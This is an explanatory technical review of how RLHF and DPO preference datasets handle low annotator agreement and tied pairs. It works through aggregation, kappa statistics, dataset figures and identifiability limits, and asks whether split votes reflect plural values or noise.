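# Low annotator agreement and tied pairs in preference datasets: plural values or annotation noise?

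## What a preference pair is and how models are trained on it

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that records which response an annotator preferred. The annotator is usually a paid person and sometimes another language model. After a language model has learned to predict text and follow instructions, developers train it on many such pairs so that it writes responses people prefer. Human labels matter most where no program can check the answer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a set of over 40,000 labelled pairs from NVIDIA, gives the example of an engaging story, whose creativity and pace can't be verified the way a sum can.

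Annotators often contradict each other or see no difference between the two responses. Some researchers treat these cases as mistakes to remove from the data. Others take them as evidence that people want different things from a language model, and think training should preserve that information. Researchers can rarely tell which view is right from the labels alone, partly because of the questions annotators are asked and partly because so little of their answers is used in training.

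### From prompt to label

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a study of why annotators disagree, includes a simple example of a preference pair. A user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response works through a numbered list of factors in 356 words, and the other answers in 53 words that it depends on the person. The pair comes from MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs, each labeled by four annotators. Two of the four are crowdworkers and two are screened experts, according to *Whose Gold?* (2026), which compares the two groups.

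On MultiPref's form, each of these four people either declares a tie or picks a response and marks it as slightly or significantly better. This gives a five-point scale with a tie in the middle.

Other datasets force a choice. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) let annotators mark either response as "slightly better", "better" or "much better", or decline to choose if both were so bad that picking a winner was pointless. It left out "equally good" to discourage neutral ratings and make annotators look harder for small differences. An annotator who finds no difference must therefore still pick a side, and the resulting "slightly better" can't be distinguished from a real but faint preference.

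In a third format, annotators don't compare responses directly. For the older HelpSteer2 dataset, they gave each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and researchers then turned the scores into pairs. Zhang and colleagues count a difference of one point as a slight preference and two or more as a significant one. If both responses get the same score, the result is an equal-reward pair, and it matters who or what did the scoring. People scored the HelpSteer2 responses, and their equal scores often resulted from the coarse scale. When Wang and colleagues checked the scores against direct comparisons, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the equal-score cases. In other datasets, a reward model or an automatic metric does the scoring. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, built tied pairs for machine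 translation by taking, for each sentence, the two different translations with the closest automatic quality scores, so no person had judged them equal.

Dataset builders then combine a pair's labels into one, usually by majority vote. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues collected three to five labels per pair on a scale from −3 to 3 without a zero. They kept the three labels closest to each other and rounded their average, discarding the pair if those three lay more than two points apart. Labels of −1, −1 and 1 average to about −0.33, which rounds to 0, so a pair can end up as "A = B" although every annotator named a winner. Wang and colleagues publish these pairs but do not train reward models on them. These are low-agreement pairs, meaning pairs with conflicting labels, whatever the cause of the conflict. They are not strictly ties, because a tie requires an annotator to have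 judged the responses equally good or given them the same score.

A response's vote share is the fraction of annotators who prefer it. If three of four annotators prefer the short necklace answer, its vote share is 0.75. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, point out that vote shares are usually unavailable, because the vast majority of datasets either used one annotator per pair or released only the aggregated winner. Two years later, *Whose Gold?* reports that datasets with each annotator's label are still scarce.

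### From label to training

After aggregation the necklace example is a triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$: the prompt $x$, the chosen response $y_w$ ("w" for winner) and the rejected response $y_l$. The older way of using it begins with a reward model, a network that assigns each response a number $r(x, y)$, its reward. To connect rewards with choices, developers mostly rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring one response to another depend only on the difference between their rewards:

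$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the annotator prefers $y_1$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. A difference of 1 gives about 0.73 and a difference of 3 about 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters $\phi$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over all pairs of

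$$L_R(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

The quantity in brackets is the reward margin, the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The loss is about 0.69 at a margin of 0 and about 0.05 at a margin of 3, and it keeps falling as the margin grows. A reinforcement learning stage then trains the language model to write responses with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

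Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the language model with parameters $\theta$ gives to response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the probability under the reference model, normally a fixed copy of the language model from before preference training. For any reward function, the policy $\pi$ that best trades reward against drift has a known form: it multiplies the reference probability of each response by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The parameter $\beta$ sets the price of drift. Solving that expression for the reward gives

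$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. It is very expensive to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another, and the Bradley–Terry model needs nothing except that difference. Putting it into the earlier loss yields the loss of direct preference optimization, or DPO:

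$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)]\big), \qquad h_\theta(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $h_\theta(y)$ compares the current model with the reference model on one response, and training again minimises the average loss over all pairs. The language model acts as its own reward model, and the reward of a response is $\beta$ times the log of the factor by which its probability has changed since training began. Training needs no reinforcement learning, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the reference model still implicitly penalises drift. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the short necklace answer and halved that of the long one. The margin is then only about 0.14, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.63. The smaller $\beta$ is, the further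 the model has to move from the reference to produce a given margin.

The DPO loss depends only on a prompt, two responses, two sets of model probabilities and $\beta$. It has no term for how many annotators agreed or how sure they were. Whether all four annotators chose the short necklace answer or only three did, the majority vote produces the same triple and the loss has the same value. The size of the training step does vary from pair to pair because, as Rafailov and colleagues show, each update is weighted by $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which is large when the model currently ranks the two responses wrongly. At the start of training the margin is zero for every pair, so this weight is one half whether the annotators were unanimous or split. The reward-model loss has the same property.

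The Bradley–Terry model treats each label as a random draw, so a reward model trained on many labels for one pair could in principle learn that the vote is close. Some researchers include every annotator's label as a separate example, so that the contested necklace pair enters three times one way and once the other. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models with and without this step. In ordinary practice, researchers lose this information by aggregating the labels or hiring only one annotator per pair. A single label gives an observed vote share of 1, which Chen and colleagues warn against confusing with unanimity among people. The plain loss also omits strength of preference, although some variants multiply the loss by it or require a wider margin for stronger preferences.

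Ties fit even less well because the triple needs a winner and a loser, so developers commonly discard them. Chen and colleagues cite Meta's language model Llama 3, whose developers trained it with DPO only on pairs whose chosen response was rated "better" or "significantly better" and left out pairs with similar responses.

### Raw agreement and kappa

Two statistics turn up constantly in descriptions of preference data. Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two annotators give the same label. With more than two annotators, the common practice is to average it over all possible twosomes. Its weakness is that people who guess also agree part of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

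$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ the agreement one would expect by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide written for medical researchers, explain that several versions exist which differ in how they define chance. In Cohen's kappa, the most widely reported, chance means that each annotator picks at random but keeps his or her own overall rate of picking each option.

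Imagine two annotators who each judge the same 100 pairs, always with one longer and one shorter response, and who agree on 70.

| | Both chose the longer | Both chose the shorter | They differed | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each chooses the longer response half the time | 35 | 35 | 30 | 70% | 50% | 0.40 |
| Each chooses the longer response 80% of the time | 65 | 5 | 30 | 70% | 68% | 0.06 |

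In the first row, the annotators disagree on 30 pairs, two fifths fewer than the 50 expected if they had tossed coins. In the second row, nearly all of their agreement comes from a strong shared preference for long responses. Kappa also depends on the number of options. If annotators can also choose a tie and all three answers are equally common, chance agreement falls to a third, and the same 70% agreement yields a kappa of 0.55. Kappas from datasets with different label formats are therefore hard to compare.

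For graded labels, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement between "much better" and "much worse" far more heavily than one between "slightly better" and "slightly worse". The result depends heavily on whether they compute it before or after filtering. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.489 for the HelpSteer2-Preference labels as collected, and 0.878 after removing outlying labels and pairs whose labels varied widely or averaged to zero. The second figure describes the data used for training and is a poor measure of how often people agree.

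### Four causes of a conflicting or tied label

Suppose the two responses are pancake recipes. An annotator who overlooks that one recipe is missing flour, or who clicks the wrong response, has made an error. The annotator would have changed the label if someone had pointed it out.

If the recipes differ only in whether they say "stir" or "mix", the annotator will think they are about equally good. He will mark a tie if he has that option, and otherwise his choice will be close to random. According to Chen and colleagues, the statisticians Rao and Kupper described this case in 1967, in which a judge cannot perceive a small difference and so has no real preference to express.

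Annotators can also have an unstable preference, or none, even when the two responses differ a good deal. For example, a person who never cooks, asked which of two very different recipes for an unfamiliar dish is better, might pick the left one today and the right one next week. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) connects this to two older lines of research. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that when people answered the same political questions again after some time, their answers on several issues correlated only weakly with their first ones, which suggested that many had no opinion and answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an annotator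 who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth training on, whereas a non-attitude carries no signal.

Finally, annotators can disagree because they have different, stable preferences. One wants the recipe in five lines, another wants the reason for every step, and each would make the same choice next month. Conflicting labels that come from such differences are pluralistic disagreement. Annotation noise is variation that reflects no lasting preference, and errors are the clearest example.

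Much of the literature uses coarser divisions. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes between noise, which comes from inattention, unclear guidelines and mistakes, and signal, which comes from personal beliefs and experience. An annotator who finds two recipes equally good, or who has no opinion, has no obvious place in this division. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of how annotators read the responses, adds low confidence as a third source of disagreement, which could cover both cases. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) separate lasting splits between people from momentary randomness and from ties or abstentions that a forced choice conceals. The meaning of "disagreement" also varies. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), it covers annotators who choose the same winner but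 grade the loser differently, which does not make the pair a low-agreement pair.

It is sometimes hard to tell whether annotators disagree because they have different preferences or because they read the instructions differently. Ghafouri and colleagues describe annotators asked to choose the more "helpful" response, which one took to mean informative and another took to mean emotionally supportive. Each would give the same answer if asked again, so their labels look like a stable difference in preference. But they are answering different questions, and clearer instructions might resolve the disagreement.

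Stable differences between annotators also vary in what they are about. Annotators who disagree over the length of a pancake recipe, or over whether it should be a numbered list, differ in taste or in what they need from the answer. Suppose instead that the request is for a foie gras recipe, and one response provides it while the other declines because of how producers treat the birds. Two annotators may disagree about this pair just as persistently, but over what is right. Only this second kind of disagreement is about values in the strict sense, so a dataset could contain a lot of pluralistic disagreement but very little moral conflict.

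## How often annotators disagree or see no difference

The best-known figures come from two papers, and both are rates of raw agreement. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes the preference data that Anthropic published as HH-RLHF. It reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the company's crowdworkers about 63% of the time. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model built to follow instructions, and reports that its training annotators agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time.

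HH-RLHF annotators had to pick a winner, so two people choosing at random would have agreed on about half the pairs. If each response was equally likely to win, 63% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only 0.26.

A rate like this doesn't measure how many pairs annotators disagree on, because that requires several labels for each pair. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 include such labels, and Zhang and colleagues used them to count the pairs on which annotators favored different responses. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) instead reports the average majority share for four datasets, which is the fraction of annotators who chose the more popular response, averaged over all pairs.

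*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) counted ties in MultiPref. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) counted them in UltraFeedback, a popular dataset in which GPT-4 scored the responses, and in conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots.

| Dataset | Who labelled | Labels per pair | Label format | Measure and result | Reported by |
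|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic crowdworkers and researchers | Two compared | Forced choice | Raw agreement: about 63% | Bai and colleagues |
| InstructGPT | OpenAI's training annotators | Two compared | Ranking of several responses | Raw agreement: 72.6% (± 1.5) | Ouyang and colleagues |
| MultiPref | Crowdworkers and experts | 4 | Five-point comparison with a tie | Diverging pairs: 39%; weighted kappa: 0.268 | Zhang and colleagues |
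| MultiPref | Crowdworkers and experts | 4 | Five-point comparison with a tie | Ties: 26% of single labels | Kaufmann and colleagues |
| MultiPref | Crowdworkers and experts | 4 | Five-point comparison with a tie | Average majority share: 63% | Halpern and colleagues |
| HelpSteer2 | US crowdworkers | 3–5 | Separate scores from 1 to 5 | Diverging pairs: 24%; weighted kappa: 0.389 | Zhang and colleagues |
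| HelpSteer2 | US crowdworkers | 3.5 on average | Separate scores from 1 to 5 | Average majority share: 74% | Halpern and colleagues |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | The HelpSteer2 crowdworkers | 3–5 | Forced choice in three strengths | Weighted kappa before filtering: 0.489 | Wang and colleagues |
| Reddit TL;DR (summaries) | People | 7.6 on average | Choice between summaries | Average majority share: 84% | Halpern and colleagues |
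| PersonalLLM | Models | 10 | Scores | Average majority share: 76% | Halpern and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | One score per response | Weighted quality score | Identical scores: 17.0% of pairs | Guo and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback, binarized | GPT-4 | One score per response | Weighted quality score | Identical scores: 12.1% of pairs | Guo and colleagues |
| Chatbot Arena conversations | The site's users | 1 | Choice with a tie | Ties: 29.4% of pairs | Guo and colleagues |

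### What counts as a diverging pair

Zhang and colleagues call a pair "diverging" if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. They leave out every pair that annotators labeled only with ties or slight preferences.

Suppose two of four MultiPref annotators find the short necklace answer slightly better, one finds the long answer slightly better, and the fourth calls it a tie. Their labels conflict, so the pair has low agreement, but it doesn't count as diverging. It would if one of the first two had called the short answer significantly better. The exclusion makes sense if the aim is to set aside pairs where no annotator had a strong preference. It also means that 39% understates how many MultiPref pairs have conflicting labels of any kind. The difference could be large, since MultiPref annotators marked more preferences as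 slight than as clear, according to Kaufmann and colleagues.

A tie doesn't contradict a vote for a winner, and when Zhang and colleagues later tested reward models, they counted a pair as high-agreement as long as no annotator preferred the answer the majority had rejected. A pair with three votes for the short answer and one tie would qualify.

In HelpSteer2, a pair with conflicting labels counts as diverging only if at least one annotator's two scores are more than one point apart. If one annotator scores the responses 4 and 3 and another scores them 3 and 4, the pair doesn't count, but it would if the first annotator's scores were 5 and 3. Each preference comes from one person's scores, so a harsh annotator and a generous one can still agree on which response is better.

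Zhang and colleagues summarise their result as more than 30% of examples across both datasets. Pooling 39% of about 10,000 pairs in one dataset with 24% of about 12,000 in HelpSteer2 gives roughly 31%.

They also apply a stricter test, which requires a significant preference on each side. This reverses the order of the two datasets, with 11% of MultiPref pairs passing and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, so which dataset is more contested depends on how strong a disagreement must be to count. Well over half of HelpSteer2's diverging pairs have significant preferences in both directions, compared with a little over a quarter of MultiPref's. The label formats may explain part of this difference. A MultiPref annotator has to state that one response is significantly better, whereas a HelpSteer2 annotator is counted as having a significant preference after scoring one response 4 and the other 2, perhaps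 without thinking of the gap as large.

### Ties from people and ties from scores

Annotators often declare a tie when they have the option. After Kaufmann and colleagues removed the longest texts from MultiPref, 26.32% of the individual labels were ties. In the Chatbot Arena conversations, where one user judges each pair, 29.4% of the judgments were ties.

HelpSteer2 annotators could not mark a pair as a tie, but many pairs still came out tied. The annotators first scored each response separately. After Wang and colleagues combined the scores, the second response was ahead in 39.3% of pairs, the first was ahead in 33.9%, and the remaining 27% or so had equal scores. The same annotators then had to pick a winner. About a third of these direct comparisons ended in a slight preference and another 22% averaged out at zero, so even with a forced choice, the annotators together expressed at most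 a slight preference in more than half of the comparisons.

The 26%, 27% and 29% are similar partly by coincidence, because they measure different things. The 26% is a share of single labels, the 27% is a share of pairs after averaging, and the 29% is a share of pairs that only one person saw. In MultiPref, four annotators could each declare a tie on a different pair, so far more than 26% of pairs may have at least one tie label.

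The ties in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4's ratings, not from human comparisons. The dataset has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each. Four responses form six pairs, which gives the 383,000 pairs that Guo and colleagues counted. GPT-4 rated each response for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and how well it expressed its own confidence, and these ratings were combined into a weighted score. In 17.0% of the pairs, both responses have the same score, though their individual ratings can differ.

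Guo and colleagues give an example from the binarized version, a widely used subset in which every row has one chosen and one rejected response. The prompt is a question about what activity Ninette de Valois was professionally involved in. Both responses give ballet as the answer and describe her as a dancer, choreographer and founder of the Royal Ballet in London. One does this in a single sentence and adds "Confidence: 95%". The other takes two sentences, lists the roles in a slightly different order and gives no confidence. GPT-4 scored both 8.5, but the dataset lists the response with the confidence statement as chosen and the other as rejected.

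A user might well care about the confidence statement, so the two responses aren't interchangeable. But the scores don't favor either, and a developer who sees only the chosen and rejected columns can't tell this pair from one whose responses GPT-4 scored far apart. About one pair in eight in the binarized set has this problem.

### Why the figures cannot be ranked

The results column doesn't by itself show which datasets are cleaner, partly because a count of pairs with any dissent tends to grow with the number of annotators per pair. Suppose that 80% of all possible annotators prefer the same response in a pair, and that a dataset builder draws annotators at random. The chance of conflicting labels is 32% with two annotators, 59% with four and 83% with eight, even though the pair and people's preferences are the same in each case.

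Small panels can also hide disagreement, because four annotators drawn from this population will all choose the same response about 41% of the time. Halpern and colleagues prove that even a model that predicted the true vote shares perfectly would appear to make errors when tested against the votes of a few annotators, because those votes are a small sample.

The average majority share is also misleading because it is well above 50% even when a few annotators vote at random. If three annotators chose by coin toss, their average majority share would be 75%, because at least two would always agree (67%) and sometimes all three would. With four annotators it would be 69%, and with eight, 64%. The 84% for Reddit TL;DR, which has 7.6 annotators per pair, is far above chance. HelpSteer2 has 3.5 annotators per pair, and its 74% would be barely above chance if every annotator cast a full vote for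 one response.

MultiPref's 63% is lower than four annotators choosing at random would produce. Its annotators are very unlikely to disagree more than they would by chance, since their kappa is positive. Halpern and colleagues presumably counted ties or slight preferences as partial votes, which pulls the average toward one half. The 63% for HH-RLHF is a different measure, the rate at which two people agree.

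The two sources also differ on the size of HelpSteer2. Halpern and colleagues list 21,000 pairs, while Zhang and colleagues list 12,000. The larger figure looks more like a count of responses, since the dataset has two responses for each of roughly 11,000 prompts.

Agreement also depends on the form of the question. In the HelpSteer data, the same annotators scored two responses separately and then compared them directly. The preferences that Zhang and colleagues derived from the separate scores have a weighted kappa of 0.389, while Wang and colleagues report 0.489 for the direct comparisons before any filtering. The two teams may not have used exactly the same pairs, but the crowdworkers and responses come from one annotation effort, so the form of the question probably explains much of the difference.

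The annotators and prompts also differ. The HH-RLHF figure compares a company's researchers with the crowdworkers it hired, who may have understood the task differently, while the InstructGPT figure compares annotators within one group. MultiPref employed 189 annotators by one count and 227 by another, and half of its labels come from experts. HelpSteer2 used about 1,000 crowdworkers in the United States. Reddit TL;DR covers only summaries. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 consist mostly of open-ended requests from real users, and MultiPref also takes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, where people can disagree about whether a model should answer. PersonalLLM has no human annotators, so its 76% measures how much models differ.

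The UltraFeedback and Chatbot Arena rows show rates of ties. They can't measure disagreement because each pair in these datasets has only one judgement. A dataset could have many ties and almost no disagreement.

### What disappears before publication

Most published preference datasets contain only one label per pair, so they usually show less disagreement than there was among the annotators. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 were originally released this way too. Zhang and colleagues collected no new labels, but released the individual ones with the support of the datasets' creators. For HelpSteer2, they also restored pairs that had been left out because annotators disagreed too much, which increased the total from about 10,000 to about 12,000. If all of the restored pairs were diverging ones, the rate of diverging pairs in the original release would be around 9%, compared with 24% in the larger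 set. The true rate for the original release is probably somewhere in between, but researchers couldn't have calculated it from the single labels.

HelpSteer2-Preference shows in more detail how filtering removes conflict. As in the later HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues kept only the three closest labels for each pair, on a scale from −3 to 3. They dropped the 10% of pairs whose three labels spanned more than two points, and another 22% whose average rounded to zero.

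Keeping only the three closest labels can discard strong disagreement. If a pair's labels are −3, 2, 2 and 3, one annotator thinks the first response is much better. The −3 is dropped, and the pair enters the training data with the second response labeled "better".

Together, the two exclusions remove every pair whose three closest labels favour different responses, and no other pairs. Three labels that favour the same response are never more than two points apart, and their average never rounds to zero, so the filter keeps the pair. If the three labels favour different responses, they are either more than two points apart or a mix of −1 and 1, whose average rounds to zero, so the filter removes the pair.

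This implies that about three in ten pairs had conflicting winners among their three closest labels, a figure Wang and colleagues do not state. The true share of low-agreement pairs must be higher, because the reduction to three labels had already excluded some dissenting labels. In the 7,118 pairs that remained (6,766 for training and 352 for validation), the labels that the researchers kept do not conflict about the winner.

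Most of the resulting rise in weighted kappa comes before the last exclusion, since dropping outlying labels and pairs with widely spread labels already brings it to 0.843. Wang and colleagues filtered the data this way because they wanted to train an accurate reward model, and they regarded a near-zero average as a low-confidence preference that might add noise. This is reasonable if most conflicting labels are mistakes or faint preferences. But if many of them come from people who want different things, the filter removes the evidence of that, and later users of the data can't check which was the case.

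### Prevalence without causes

Although the counts differ, they leave little doubt that contested and tied pairs are common, so a developer who treats every pair as a clear preference is wrong about a large part of the data. When several people labelled each pair, they gave opposing labels to between a quarter and two fifths of pairs, even under definitions that leave out some of the conflict. When people could declare a tie, they did so more than a quarter of the time.

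An agreement rate alone can't establish why annotators disagree, because different causes can produce the same rate. InstructGPT's rate of 72.6% would arise if about 84% of annotators favoured the same response on every pair, or if annotators agreed completely on 45% of pairs and chose at random on the other 55%. In the first case, the dissenting 16% might be a lasting minority with its own tastes, or they might be different people each time who misread something. In the second, the annotators choosing at random might find the two responses equally good, or they might have no preference at all.

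## Why a split vote does not reveal its cause

Hiring more annotators would not show why a vote is split if each of them labels a pair only once. Suppose so many people compare two responses, A and B, that researchers know the vote share exactly, and 60% choose A. In one possible population, everyone slightly prefers A, with the same reward gap of ln 1.5 (about 0.41), and answers with the randomness that the Bradley–Terry model assumes, so each person has a 60% chance of choosing A. In another, 60% of people firmly prefer A, the other 40% firmly prefer B, and everyone would give the same answer every time.

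If a researcher picks a person at random and records one label, that label is A with probability 0.6 in both populations. Each further label comes from a new person, so any given sequence of labels has the same probability in both populations. No statistical method can therefore use these labels to tell the populations apart, however many the researcher collects.

Other populations could also produce a 60–40 split in favor of A. Perhaps 80% of people see no difference and choose at random while 20% prefer A, or everyone prefers A but the form is so confusing that 40% of clicks are wrong.

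Saravanan and colleagues work out exactly how much a vote share leaves open. They describe a pair by three numbers. The first, $\mu$, is the average direction of preference, from −1 (everyone chooses B) to 1 (everyone chooses A), so a 60/40 vote gives 0.2. The second, $\tau$, measures persistent disagreement: it is the variance, from person to person, of the average answer each would give if asked many times. The third, $\alpha$, is the share of answers that would have been a tie or an abstention if the form had allowed it. With one forced choice per person, the data determine $\mu$ and leave the other two free within these limits:

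$$\alpha \le 1 - |\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2$$

With a 60/40 vote, between 0% and 80% of the answers could be hidden ties. If none are, $\tau$ can range from 0, if everyone shares the same weak preference, to 0.96, if people are firmly split. A 90/10 vote narrows the ranges to at most 20% hidden ties and a $\tau$ of at most 0.36, but only a unanimous vote determines both values. These ranges assume that people without a preference pick each side equally often. If, for example, they favour the response on the left by an unknown amount, the data no longer determine $\mu$ either.

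When there are more than two responses, pairwise votes are also not enough to determine what share of people would rank a given response first, as Halpern and colleagues point out. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50/50, and nobody ranks B first. If the two halves instead rank them B, A, C and C, A, B, every pair still splits 50/50, but half the population ranks B first.

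### What several labels from one person add

Even when labels are anonymous, votes on several pairs can sometimes rule out the simplest explanation, that everyone shares one set of rewards and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model. Under that explanation the odds multiply, so if A beats B by 60 to 40 and B beats C by 60 to 40, A should beat C by about 69 to 31. A clearly different result would refute it. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove that some mixtures of Bradley–Terry annotators fit no single Bradley–Terry model. But a bad fit doesn't establish that groups have different preferences, because people could all be alike and choose in a way that Bradley–Terry doesn't describe. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) therefore distinguishes the choice probabilities that the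 data encode from whether Bradley–Terry rewards can reproduce them.

Knowing which labels came from the same person helps much more. Suppose A is a short response and B is a long one, and each annotator labels a second pair of one short and one long response, which also splits 60/40.

| Population | Chose short twice | Chose long twice | Chose one of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone weakly prefers short | 36% | 16% | 48% |
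| 60% firmly prefer short, 40% firmly prefer long | 60% | 40% | 0% |

The vote share on each pair is 60% in both rows. In the first population, a person's answer to one pair does not help predict their answer to the other. In the second, it predicts the other answer perfectly, because the same stable preference produced both answers.

Shirali and colleagues use this pattern to estimate how much reward gaps vary between people. They need only pairs of labels known to come from the same person, not names or demographic data. They use these to train a model to predict how likely one person is to give any two labels. With this model, they estimate the chance that one person would choose the same response twice from the same pair of responses, and compare it with the chance that two different people would both choose it. In the table's second population, these chances are 0.60 and 0.36 for the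 short response, and the difference of 0.24 is the variance between people. In the first population, both are 0.36. Shirali and colleagues prove that without any link between labels, the usual kind of estimator, which minimises an average loss, cannot reliably recover this variance.

The method can miss firm disagreement when the two pairs test different preferences. If people split firmly over length in one pair and over politeness in the other, and the two tastes are unrelated, their answers will be distributed as in the first row, exactly as if everyone had a weak preference. Asking the same person the same question again avoids this. A strong correlation shows only that something about the annotators is stable. That could be a taste or a fixed reading of the instructions, and Saravanan and colleagues count both under $\tau$.

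### Votes don't record how much people care

The right decision differs between the two populations. If everyone weakly prefers A, a model that gives A serves everyone slightly better, but if the population is firmly split, the same model gives 40% of people a response they would have rejected, and the harm depends on how much they mind.

Suppose the 60% gain 1 unit of benefit from getting A instead of B, the 40% gain 5 from getting B instead of A, and everyone votes for their favourite without error. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to this 60/40 vote gives A the higher reward, again by 0.41. But B is better on average, by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 units. Giving each person their own favourite would add another 0.6 on average. The label data are the same as in the population where A was best for everyone.

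*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more concrete case. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Most customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This makes the answers slightly better for the majority and much worse for students who need the grant to afford college.

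Votes reflect strength of feeling only up to a point. In the Bradley–Terry model, people make fewer random errors when the gap in reward between two responses is larger, but nobody can choose a response more than 100% of the time. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which 90% of people prefer the second of two responses by 0.5, while the other 10% find it offensive and prefer the first by 10.5. The first response has the higher average reward, 0.5 against −0.1, but the second wins about 56% of the votes. The vote would be almost the same if the offended minority preferred the first response by only 5.

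Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone when people vote without error. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any model in which choice probabilities change smoothly with rewards. In one of their proofs, an arbitrary population becomes 1% of a larger one in which everyone else is indifferent, and the rewards of that 1% are multiplied by 100. The average reward of each response is unchanged, but nearly all the labels are now coin tosses. As the group's share shrinks and the multiplier grows to match, the data look more and more alike whichever response is best on average, so an algorithm cannot learn the ranking from them.

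The figure of 1.4 in the 60/40 example assumes that one person's gain of 5 is five times as large as another's gain of 1, which the votes can't show. If the minority's gain were 1.5 on the majority's scale, A and B would tie, and if it were smaller, A would be better. Economists have long disputed whether such comparisons make sense. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, cite a 1977 result by d'Aspremont and Gevers, who traced Arrow's theorem on the impossibility of a fair voting rule to the assumption that preferences are only rankings, which can't be compared between people. Averaging becomes a coherent rule once some comparison is allowed.

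Echenique and colleagues propose inferring the missing information from response times. They use a standard psychological model in which a person gathers evidence for one option or the other until it reaches a threshold, so a stronger preference leads to a faster choice. If everyone has the same threshold, choices and response times together are enough to estimate the average preference, even with a single answer from each anonymous person. In their experiments on simulated data and on people's choices between sooner and later rewards, this method worked where choices alone left a persistent error. They did not test it on comparisons of language model responses, and the standard datasets of these comparisons don't record response times. A shared threshold also assumes that people are comparable, and if that assumption fails, a hasty annotator can't be distinguished from one with a strong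 preference.

The Bradley–Terry model makes the same assumption in another form. When researchers apply one logistic function to everybody, they treat a person's more consistent answers as evidence of larger reward differences between the responses, but that person may only be more careful.

### Pooled rewards follow the Borda count

With two responses, a reward model trained on everyone's labels sides with the majority. With more, it follows a different voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved in 2023 that Bradley–Terry training on pooled labels ranks responses by a form of Borda count, which is a response's average win rate against the alternatives:

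$$\text{BC}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]$$

Here $y'$ is a response drawn from the comparison data, and $P(y \succ y')$ is the share of people who prefer $y$ to $y'$. The proof assumes unlimited labels and a reward model flexible enough to give each response any value. Shirali and colleagues adapted the proof to DPO, where the rewards implied by the language model's probabilities have the same order.

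The reason lies in what training does to the loss. At its minimum, each response's average win rate as predicted by the model equals the one in the data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))\big] = \text{BC}(y)$$

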